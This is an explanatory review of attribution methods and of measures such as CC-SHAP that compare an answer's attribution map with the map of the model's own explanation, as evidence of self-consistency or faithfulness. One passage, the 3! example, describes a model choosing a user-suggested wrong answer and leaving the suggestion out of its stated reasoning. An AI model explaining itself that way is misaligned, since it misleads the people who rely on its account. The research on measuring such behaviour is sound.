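# Agreement between attribution maps as evidence when attribution methods disagree

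## What is an attribution map, and which claims rest on comparing two of them?

An attribution map is a list of scores, one for each part of a model's input, showing how much that part contributed to a chosen output. The parts are pixels or patches for an image, and words or word fragments (tokens) for text. An attribution method is a procedure for computing such a map, and researchers have proposed dozens of them. They usually display the map as a heat map. Engineers use these maps to find out why a classifier went wrong. Researchers have also begun to compare maps. If a language model's answer and its explanation of that answer have similar maps, they treat this as evidence that the explanation draws on what the answer depended on.

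Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained the language model T5 to answer commonsense questions and justify its answers. One question was "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The model answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The wording of the explanation does not show whether the same words in the question influenced both the answer and the explanation. One map can score each word of the question for its contribution to the answer, and a second can score the same words for their contribution to the explanation. Perhaps "friends" contributed most to the answer, while the explanation, which repeats much of the question, depended more on "people" and "trying".

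### How the methods compute their scores

Every method explains a single number, the attribution target, written here as $f(x)$ for an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. For an answer it is typically the probability of the answer's words or the logarithm of that probability. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for pictures and, for text, an embedding of zeros (an embedding is the vector of numbers by which a model represents a token). A map $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ has the property of completeness if its scores account for the whole difference between the input and the baseline:

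$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The simplest method is the gradient,

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the target changes when feature $i$ changes very slightly. In text, each token's embedding has many coordinates, so the gradient for one token is itself a vector and the researcher must reduce it to one score. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared two ways of doing this and kept the sum of absolute values, which discards the sign. The gradient also has a blind spot. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is higher than at the baseline $x' = 0$ and nothing but $x$ has changed.

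Input times gradient,

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

weights the sensitivity by the size of the feature. For a linear model and a zero baseline its scores are complete; for other models they generally are not, and it shares the blind spot.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

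$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

In the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. Completeness holds in general by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Other methods remove features and observe what happens to the output. Occlusion removes one at a time:

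$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to its baseline value. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, also considers what a feature adds when other features are missing. Let $F$ be the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. Then

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

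The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the subset $S$, and the weights make the sum an average over all orders in which the features could be added one by one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) develops SHAP from this idea, setting $v(S)$ to the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. Most models cannot process an input with missing features, so users have to fill in replacement values, and even twenty tokens have more than a million subsets. Users of SHAP therefore work with approximations.

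LIME replaces the model near one input with a simpler one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many copies of the input with some words deleted, record the model's output for each copy, and fit a linear model to the results. The map is the set of weights $w$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2 ,$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words it retains, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to copies close to the original. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the result readable. The scores need not add up to the model's output, as Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, point out.

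Attention weights are a different kind of object. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each position in the text gathers information from other positions in proportion to

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the model computes for positions $i$ and $j$. Some researchers read $\alpha_{ij}$ as the importance of token $j$. The weights are a by-product of the computation, though, and do not divide up the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, recount the standard objection that quite different attention patterns can go with nearly the same prediction.

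Sarpong and Commey also use a two-feature model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), to show how much the map depends on such choices. They work out the Integrated Gradients maps and the Shapley map for the zero baseline; the other rows follow from the definitions above.

| Method | Baseline | Map | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Input times gradient | none | (1, 1) | 2 |
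| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | 1 |
| Shapley value | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Shapley value | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The output is 1 at the input and 0 at either baseline, so a complete map must sum to 1. Occlusion exceeds this total because removing either feature makes the product 0, so each feature is credited with the full output. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature has the same value as in the input, so its attribution is 0. All of these maps are correct, but they measure different things about the same model.

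### Measuring how similar two maps are

Four measures recur in this literature. Cosine similarity treats the maps $a$ and $b$ as arrows and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} .$$

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only their order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and there are no ties,

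$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Kendall's tau also uses only the order of the features. It counts the pairs of features that both maps put in the same order, subtracts the number of pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. These three measures run from −1 to 1. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-ranked features that the two maps have in common, and it runs from 0 to 1. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives the formula under the name "feature agreement".

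In an invented example, the words "hamburger", "friends" and "people" from the hamburger question have scores of (2, 6, 1) for the answer and (5, 4, 1) for the explanation. The cosine is (10 + 24 + 1) / (√41 × √42), or about 0.84. The ranks are (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), so the squared differences sum to 2 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Kendall's tau is 1/3, because two of the three pairs of words are in the same order in both maps and one is reversed. The top-1 overlap is 0, since "friends" ranks first in one map and "hamburger" in the other, and the top-2 overlap is 1. Depending on the measure, agreement between the same two maps ranges from none to perfect. The top-2 overlap is less impressive than it looks, because any two pairs drawn from three words share at least one word.

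The sign of a score can also affect measured agreement. If "hamburger" made the explanation less likely, with a score of −5, the cosine would drop to 0.36. Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau would stay at 0.5 and 1/3 in this case, and the top-2 overlap would stay at 1 if features were ranked by absolute size. Practitioners in the study behind *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) regarded both opposite signs and a different order among the top features as disagreements. The paper therefore defines stricter versions of top-*k* overlap that count a shared feature only if its sign, its rank, or both also match.

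### Two kinds of agreement

These measures serve two purposes that are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is identical. In cross-output agreement, one method produces maps for two different outputs, and researchers offer the similarity of those maps as evidence about the model. When the outputs are an answer and the model's own explanation of it, this agreement is usually called self-consistency, although some authors also use that word for tests that compute no maps and only check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

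Cross-method agreement compares maps that different methods produce for the same output. It bears on whether the methods, and so any finding of cross-output agreement, can be trusted. Even two complete methods can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, producing the map (1, 0), while the Shapley value splits the credit equally, producing (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

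Suppose this function is the target for a model's answer, and the target for its explanation is $x_1$, for which both methods give the map (1, 0). The cosine between the answer and explanation maps is then 1 under Integrated Gradients and 0.71 under the Shapley value, although the model is the same. An investigator who ran only Integrated Gradients would report a perfect match. The problem also occurs with real language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) found that LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients often favour different explanations of the same answer.

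### Faithfulness, plausibility and the claims at stake

Most claims that people base on matching maps are about faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. In their worst case, a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made that prediction.

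Maps need the same scrutiny as explanations in words. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The maps would help users make better decisions, because sensible-looking maps would accompany correct outputs, but every map would misrepresent what the model relied on. They conclude that neither human judgement of an explanation's quality nor users' success at a task can establish faithfulness. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful and suggest that researchers measure faithfulness by degree.

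A single map can support a useful claim. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. A LIME map for one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Three claims that rest on comparing two maps go further.

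The most ambitious claim is that the reason a model states is the one that led to its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the input tokens contribute similarly to it and to the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues likewise treat such agreement as necessary but not sufficient, so a mismatch counts against the explanation but a match does not confirm it. Agreement may not even be necessary, since an honest account of why "indigestion" is the wrong choice might draw on words that hardly affected the answer.

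A second claim is that the explanation leaves out no cue that influenced the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of a multiple-choice question asking what 3! equals, to which the user adds that the suggested answer is 3. The model reasons that 3! = 3 and chooses that answer without mentioning the suggestion. If the suggestion scored high for the answer and low for the reasoning, comparing the maps would expose it. But the suggestion may have shaped both, and then the maps would match and the comparison would miss it. To support this claim, an investigator must also check whether the explanation mentions the highest-scoring words.

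The third claim, that two outputs rest on the same evidence, is closest to what the maps measure. It applies to any two outputs, whether or not one explains the other, and the first claim depends on it. But the scores alone don't establish it, because they measure how much a word contributed, not how the model used it. For example, "friends" could score equally for "have fun" and for the explanation even if it suggested a pleasant occasion in one case and supplied the subject of the sentence in the other.

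## How is agreement between an answer and its explanation measured?

Researchers measure this agreement mainly by deleting the words that rank highest in one output's map and checking whether the other output gets worse, or by computing the similarity of the two maps directly. Wiegreffe et al. (2021) used deletion. Parcalabescu and Frank built a similarity score called CC-SHAP, which later studies have adopted.

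### Deleting one output's words and scoring the other

Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Base (220 million parameters) to write a label and an explanation as one string, using datasets with human-written explanations. CoS-E contains commonsense questions like the one about the hamburger, with either three or five answer choices, depending on the version. E-SNLI contains over half a million pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral", because the child might not be the woman's daughter.

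The attribution target for each token $k$ that the model writes is its logit $\ell_k$, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Adding up over the tokens of the label ($L$) and over those of the explanation ($R$) gives one map for each:

$$a_i^{\text{label}} = \sum_{k \in L} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_1, \qquad a_i^{\text{expl}} = \sum_{k \in R} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_1 .$$

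Here $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. For the hamburger question, the label map gave high scores to the words "have fun" in the list of choices. The explanation map was flatter, with peaks at words such as "trying".

Before comparing the maps, Wiegreffe and colleagues checked that the gradient finds important tokens. They masked the top 10, 20 or 30% of tokens in every example, trained a new model on the masked data, and compared it with a model trained on data with the same share of random tokens masked. Compared with random masking, masking the top tokens in the label map lowered label accuracy more, and masking the top tokens in the explanation map made the explanations worse.

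The same check helped in choosing an attribution method, but it did not single out one map. The plain gradient and input times gradient did about equally well, yet on average their top 10% of tokens overlapped by only 17%, their top 20% by 24% and their top 30% by 31%. Two random selections would overlap by about 10, 20 and 30%. Two methods can therefore pass this check while agreeing on the important tokens little more often than chance.

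Explanation quality is harder to score than label accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model to answer from the question alone and another to answer from the question and an explanation, and defined the quality score as the accuracy gained by reading the explanation. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, explanations written by people raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, while T5's own explanations lowered it by 6, even with nothing masked. Masking lowers the score further until the explanations turn into gibberish. The model that reads them then probably starts to ignore them, and the score climbs back towards zero. The researchers therefore required harmful masking to score lower than random masking before this turning point and higher after it.

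Wiegreffe and colleagues then swapped the maps. On three-choice CoS-E, masking the tokens that ranked highest for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking those that ranked highest for the label. Masking the label's top tokens also harmed the explanations more than random masking did, according to the two rules. E-SNLI and five-choice CoS-E showed the same pattern, and they concluded that T5's labels and explanations are associated.

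The evidence is clearer in one direction, where a fall in label accuracy has only one plausible interpretation. In the other direction, a quality score either above or below the random one can count as damage, depending on where the turning point lies. The standard for success was also low, because a result "notably different from random" in at least one direction was enough, and the paper does not define "notably". Parcalabescu and Frank suggest that such loose thresholds may be why the explanations passed.

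### High cosine, no rank correlation

Wiegreffe and colleagues also directly computed the similarity of the two maps in a preliminary analysis, reported in an appendix to one version of the paper. The results pointed in opposite directions. The values below are the centres of the distributions over examples.

| Dataset | Cosine similarity | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| CoS-E, three choices | 0.83 | 0.06 |
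| CoS-E, five choices | 0.84 | −0.01 |

The maps nearly match when compared by cosine similarity, but their token rankings are almost uncorrelated by Kendall's tau. The researchers suspected that the maps were too flat, and found that the scores were fairly close to uniform.

The arithmetic supports their suspicion. Because the scores are sums of absolute values, none of them is negative, and any two flat maps of this kind point in roughly the same direction. Suppose that two maps have nothing to do with each other, and that in each the standard deviation of the scores is $s$ times their mean. For long inputs, the cosine will then be close to

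$$\frac{1}{1+s^2} .$$

With $s = 0.4$ this is 0.86, in the middle of the reported range. A cosine of this size is therefore no evidence of agreement unless the maps are clearly uneven. Kendall's tau has the opposite weakness. Tiny differences between nearly equal scores can reorder the whole list, so a value near zero may understate the agreement. Deletion is less sensitive to both problems because it depends only on which tokens fall into the top group.

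### How CC-SHAP works

CC-SHAP uses signed Shapley values instead of gradients. Parcalabescu and Frank designed it for models that generate text one token at a time. It has four steps.

1. Take one generated token $t$ and compute the Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ of every input token $j$. The target is typically the probability of token $t$, which the model recomputes with different subsets of the input masked. For an input of $p$ tokens, the method samples $2p+1$ subsets at random instead of running all $2^p$. For twenty tokens that means 41 subsets.
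2. Divide each value by the total size of all the values for that generated token, which gives a contribution ratio between −1 and 1:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|} .$$

3. Average the ratios over all $T$ tokens of the output:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t .$$

4. Do this for the answer and for the explanation, and subtract the cosine distance between the two maps from one. Since cosine distance is itself one minus cosine similarity, the result is simply the cosine of the two maps.

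To get an explanation, the user has to add text to the prompt, such as "Why?". The comparison uses only the tokens of the original input.

The following invented example has three input words, a one-token answer and a two-token explanation.

| | hamburger | friends | people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, Shapley values | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Answer, ratios | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Explanation token 1, Shapley values | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
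| Explanation token 1, ratios | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Explanation token 2, Shapley values | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Explanation token 2, ratios | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Explanation, average ratios | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The cosine between the answer's ratios and the explanation's average ratios is 0.365 / (0.678 × 0.579), or about 0.93. Without the division in step 2, the explanation map would be proportional to (−0.08, 0.32, 0.10) and the score would be 0.68. The division gives both explanation tokens equal weight, although the input affected token 1's probability far less than token 2's. A token that the input hardly influenced would contribute noise at full weight, so Parcalabescu and Frank added a check to catch such tokens.

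"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" describes CC-SHAP as free of input edits, because nobody has to write a misleading hint or insert a word and then judge the response. But computing Shapley values requires running the model on many incomplete versions of the input, so the score depends on how the model behaves when words are missing, much as the results of deletion tests do.

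### Scores for eleven language models

Parcalabescu and Frank computed CC-SHAP for eleven openly available models: GPT-2, and the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). A base model has learned only to continue text, and a chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. They used 100 examples from each of five tasks: E-SNLI, the commonsense test ComVE, and three reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The models explained themselves either after answering (post hoc) or by writing out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought).

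Mean scores ranged from −0.37 (base Mistral's chain of thought on logical deduction) to 0.35 (GPT-2's chain of thought on ComVE). The table shows the post-hoc scores, with the base version's score to the left of each arrow and the chat version's to the right.

| Model | E-SNLI | Disambiguation | ComVE | Causal judgement | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 → 0.13 | −0.05 → 0.10 | −0.04 → −0.03 | −0.14 → 0.08 | −0.11 → 0.02 |
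| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 → 0.15 | −0.03 → 0.25 | −0.04 → 0.02 | −0.27 → 0.13 | −0.10 → 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 → 0.18 | −0.19 → 0.13 | −0.09 → 0.11 | −0.25 → 0.16 | −0.08 → 0.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 → 0.16 | −0.09 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.12 | 0.05 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.26 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.05 → 0.16 |

For LLaMA 2 and Mistral, the chat version scored higher than the base version in all fifteen post-hoc comparisons and in thirteen of the fifteen with chain of thought. Falcon's chat versions scored higher in only four of ten comparisons with chain of thought. Parcalabescu and Frank see the difference between chat and base versions as a further effect of instruction training. It may also arise because a base model can respond to "Why?" with text that isn't an explanation, in which case there is little reason to expect that text's attribution map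 to match the answer's. Model size showed no clear relation to the score.

Even the best of these averages are low, but they are not comparable with the cosines of 0.83 to 0.89 for T5. T5's maps had no negative scores, so even unrelated maps could have a high cosine, whereas unrelated signed maps should score around zero. A high CC-SHAP score also doesn't indicate a capable model. GPT-2 had the highest score in the study but answered 49% of those ComVE questions correctly, and guessing would have yielded 50%.

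Computing CC-SHAP takes around four minutes per example, but the scores are stable. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the ComVE runs three times with seven models, and CC-SHAP varied much less than the other tests they tried. They attribute this to the input contributions, which were almost equal across runs even though the models wrote different explanations each time. However, a score that hardly changes when the explanation does may not be very sensitive to the explanation's content.

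### How other tests of self-consistency compare

Other researchers had already built tests that change the input or the model's written reasoning and observe whether the answer changes, without computing attribution maps. Parcalabescu and Frank ran these tests on the same models and examples. The table shows the share of E-SNLI examples that passed for base LLaMA 2 7B and for GPT-2.

| Test | Change | An example passes if | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-2 |
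|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Edits | Insert words into the input | the answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the words | 65% | 58% |
| Biasing Features | Suggest an answer | the answer stays the same, or the reasoning mentions the suggestion | 1% | 100% |
| Early Answering | Cut the reasoning short | the answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| Adding Mistakes | Insert an error into the reasoning | the answer changes | 58% | 0% |
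| Filler Tokens | Replace the reasoning with dots | the answer changes | 57% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the start of the reasoning | the answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |

For LLaMA 2 7B, the results range from 1% to 65%. Biasing Features alone would suggest that the model almost never explains itself consistently, while Counterfactual Edits alone would suggest that it usually does. GPT-2's results show one source of this spread. Its answers do not change in any of the five tests other than Counterfactual Edits, so it always passes those that reward a stable answer and always fails those that reward a changed one. These results therefore provide no evidence about its explanations. CC-SHAP avoids this problem because the input contributions differ from example to example even when the answer never changes.

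Nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful, so Parcalabescu and Frank could not check whether CC-SHAP is correct. They could only measure how far it agrees with the other tests. Across tasks and models, it correlated most often with Counterfactual Edits, but on E-SNLI even that correlation lay between −0.06 and 0.12. Adding Mistakes had the second-highest number of positive correlations with CC-SHAP and the highest number of negative ones. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore describe all these tests, including their own, as measures of self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

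### Answers and explanations about images

When a model answers questions about pictures, its answer may depend mainly on the wording of the question while its explanation depends more on the image. In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (2018), Jialin Wu and Raymond Mooney made maps with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that scores regions of an image, and measured agreement as the cosine similarity between the answer's map and the explanation's map. They also trained the model on this measure. Using human explanations that had passed a faithfulness filter, rather than randomly chosen ones, raised the average score by 7%, and adding a penalty for mismatched maps raised it by a further 11%. Because such training rewards matching maps directly, a match is then weaker evidence that the model's explanations are faithful.

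Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, replaced Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients and compared the answer's map with the explanation's, separately for text and image. He rescaled each cosine similarity to a range of 0 to 1, so 0.5 means the maps are unrelated. In one example, the answer to a question about protective gear was "no", and the explanation was "he is skateboarding". The skateboarder and the board counted slightly against the answer but in favour of the explanation, and the image score was 0.03.

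Ambsdorf also tested the measure on versions of a model that should differ in faithfulness. One module of the model answers the question, and another writes the explanation using the first module's internal features and the text of the question and answer. He expected explanations to be most faithful when the explanation module received only the features, and least faithful when it received only the text. On e-SNLI-VE, a version of E-SNLI with pictures, the text scores followed this order: 0.65 with only the features, 0.52 for the full model and 0.45 with only the text. On the question-answering dataset VQA-X, however, the features-only version scored lowest, at 0.49, compared with 0.64 for the full model and 0.60 for the text-only version. Ambsdorf suggests that VQA-X may be too small for the expected effect to appear, but this has not been confirmed.

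He also compared map similarity with two deletion measures. One removes the features that mattered most to the explanation and records how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. This resembles the swap that Wiegreffe and colleagues performed, but without retraining. Correlations between map similarity and the deletion measures stayed below 0.2 for every version of the model on both datasets, so examples that look consistent by map similarity often do not look consistent by deletion.

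Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied CC-SHAP to four vision-language models with 7 billion parameters each. They also calculated what share of the total contribution came from text and what share from the image, ignoring signs. The table gives post-hoc results for VQA, where models answer freely, and for VALSE, where they choose between a correct caption and one with a small error. Arrows run from text's share of the contribution to the answer to its share for the explanation.

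| Model | VQA: text share | VQA: CC-SHAP | VALSE: text share | VALSE: CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% → 63% | 0.22 | 88% → 71% | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% → 69% | −0.07 | 96% → 85% | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% → 84% | 0.12 | 91% → 87% | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% → 83% | 0.43 | 87% → 85% | 0.12 |

In every model, the image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer, and this shift was usually larger with chain of thought. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this inconsistent, asking why a model that barely used the image to answer should use it to explain the answer. They believe the shift partly accounts for the negative scores, but it cannot account for all of them. On VALSE, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna shifted by 4 points and mPLUG-Owl3 by 2, yet one had a negative score and the other a positive one. On VQA, BakLLaVA shifted by 24 points and still scored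 0.22.

An explanation can also depend more on the image than the answer did simply because it describes more of the picture. When asked where the horse was in one picture, BakLLaVA answered "On sidewalk", and the image supplied 10% of the contribution. The image's share rose to 36% in the explanation, which went on to describe the rider, the reins, several cars and the traffic lights. The model may have guessed the answer from the question and used the image afterwards to support it, or it may have processed the image thoroughly before answering and used more of it later to describe the other objects. Comparing the maps cannot distinguish these cases.

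### Uses since 2025

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to current systems. The procedures are still used. In 2025, Admoni and colleagues applied the idea to more than 85,000 model decisions, using LIME and a form of Integrated Gradients instead of Shapley values. They found that Spearman's correlation separated good explanations from poor ones better than cosine similarity did.

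Two papers use CC-SHAP in applied work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) adapts it to models that classify emails, scoring how much each token of an email contributes to the verdict and to the explanation. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) uses it to study quantization, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision to save memory.

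CC-SHAP is only the cosine of two maps of the input, but some later work describes it less cautiously than the original work did. The quantization study lists it among its faithfulness metrics, and the phishing study presents it as a way to quantify how well a prediction "aligns with its core reasoning and decision-making processes".

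## What exactly does a map explain when the output is generated text?

A language model writes an answer or an explanation one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of a whole response $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\, P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

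Each factor has its own map, and in each map the model's earlier words can share the credit with the prompt. A classifier's single output raises no such problem. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the investigator has made five choices:

- **Score:** the quantity to explain, such as a token's logit, probability or log-probability.
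- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed. A fixed token remains in the model's input at its real value, but the attribution method does not vary it.
- **Output:** the token or stretch of text to explain. Together with the score, this makes up the attribution target.
- **Process:** how the model generates text. Most models write from left to right, while a masked-diffusion model starts from blanks and fills them in over several passes.
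- **Eligible features:** the parts of the input that may receive credit.

Nguyen calls a full set of choices an Attribution Contract.

### Three maps of one translation

In Nguyen's example, a model is prompted to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". Integrated Gradients, the only method used, yields three maps.

| Map | Output | Eligible features | Held fixed |
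|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | prompt and "Le chien est" | nothing |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | prompt | "Le chien est" |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | prompt | the generated text |

The local map assigns most of the credit to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely to come next. The prompt-conditioned map assigns most of it to "black". The span-level map covers the whole sentence, so "dog" can also receive credit for helping to produce "chien".

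Holding the French words fixed removes their entries from the map and, with some attribution methods, can also change the scores of the other words. For the product $x_1x_2$ discussed earlier, Integrated Gradients split the credit equally when both features started from zero, but gave all of it to one feature when the other stayed at 1. If "black" and the French words combine in this way, fixing the French words doubles the score of "black". The plain gradient would give "black" the same score in both cases, because it is computed only at the real input.

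### Credit on the model's own words

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a false statement. A local map of that statement assigns most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary and little to the document. Those words may have made the statement likely, but the document may have led the model to write them. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a map that the document had nothing to do with the error. To find out which passage of the document contributed, the investigator has to hold the summary fixed and assign credit only to the document.

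Nguyen measured how attribution is divided among the parts of the context, using the language model OLMoE-1B-7B and 120 prompts from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, and Nguyen used Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero embeddings to explain each token's logit. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the absolute attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to chat-formatting tokens, much of it to the marker at the start, which tends to attract attention but carries no content.

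Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens.

| Comparison | Spearman's correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens eligible vs held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit vs log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit vs probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability vs probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because a token's probability and its log-probability always rise and fall together. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability itself. At a single point, this factor rescales every feature's attribution equally, so their ranking does not change. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over many points between the baseline and the input. Explaining the probability gives more weight to points where the token is already likely, and different features may matter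 there.

All of these comparisons use the same model, attribution method and generated tokens. An investigator who computes one map for an answer's probability and another for an explanation's log-probability could therefore find that the maps differ considerably for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

The conditioning can also involve the model's internal decisions. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and a router sends every token to a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router can switch sub-networks. The output then jumps, and completeness fails because the gradient does not capture the jump. On 60 questions, with 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output was 47% of that change. When Nguyen fixed the router's selection to match the real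 input, the gap fell to 17%.

To see whether the generation process matters too, Nguyen ran the same check on Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model that fills in blanks in an order that stays fixed during attribution. Steerling-8B's gap mostly shrank as the number of steps grew, whereas OLMoE's gap was erratic when the router was free to switch. The two models differ in many other ways, so the generation process alone may not explain this contrast.

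The incomplete maps were still useful. Removing tokens in the order of OLMoE's map lowered the target faster than removing them in random order for 91% of the generated tokens, and restoring them in the map's order did better than random order for 78%. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to success in either test. For these tests, Nguyen recommends altering only the eligible features and rescoring the original text, since having the model write a new response after each deletion would measure something else.

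The percentages come from short factual answers and a single attribution method, so they may be quite different for long explanations.

### Tracing influence through intermediate tokens

When a model reasons before it answers, much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the reasoning, and a map that holds the generated tokens fixed misses that influence. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-8B on a task that requires finding several items in a long text, using AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer. Between about 80% and more than 90% of the answer's attribution went to the reasoning, and the share grew as the reasoning became longer. The prompt scores were also less informative when the model reasoned first. Only the top-scoring 10% of prompt tokens were counted, and they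 included 26% of the relevant tokens when the model answered directly but less than 10% when it reasoned first.

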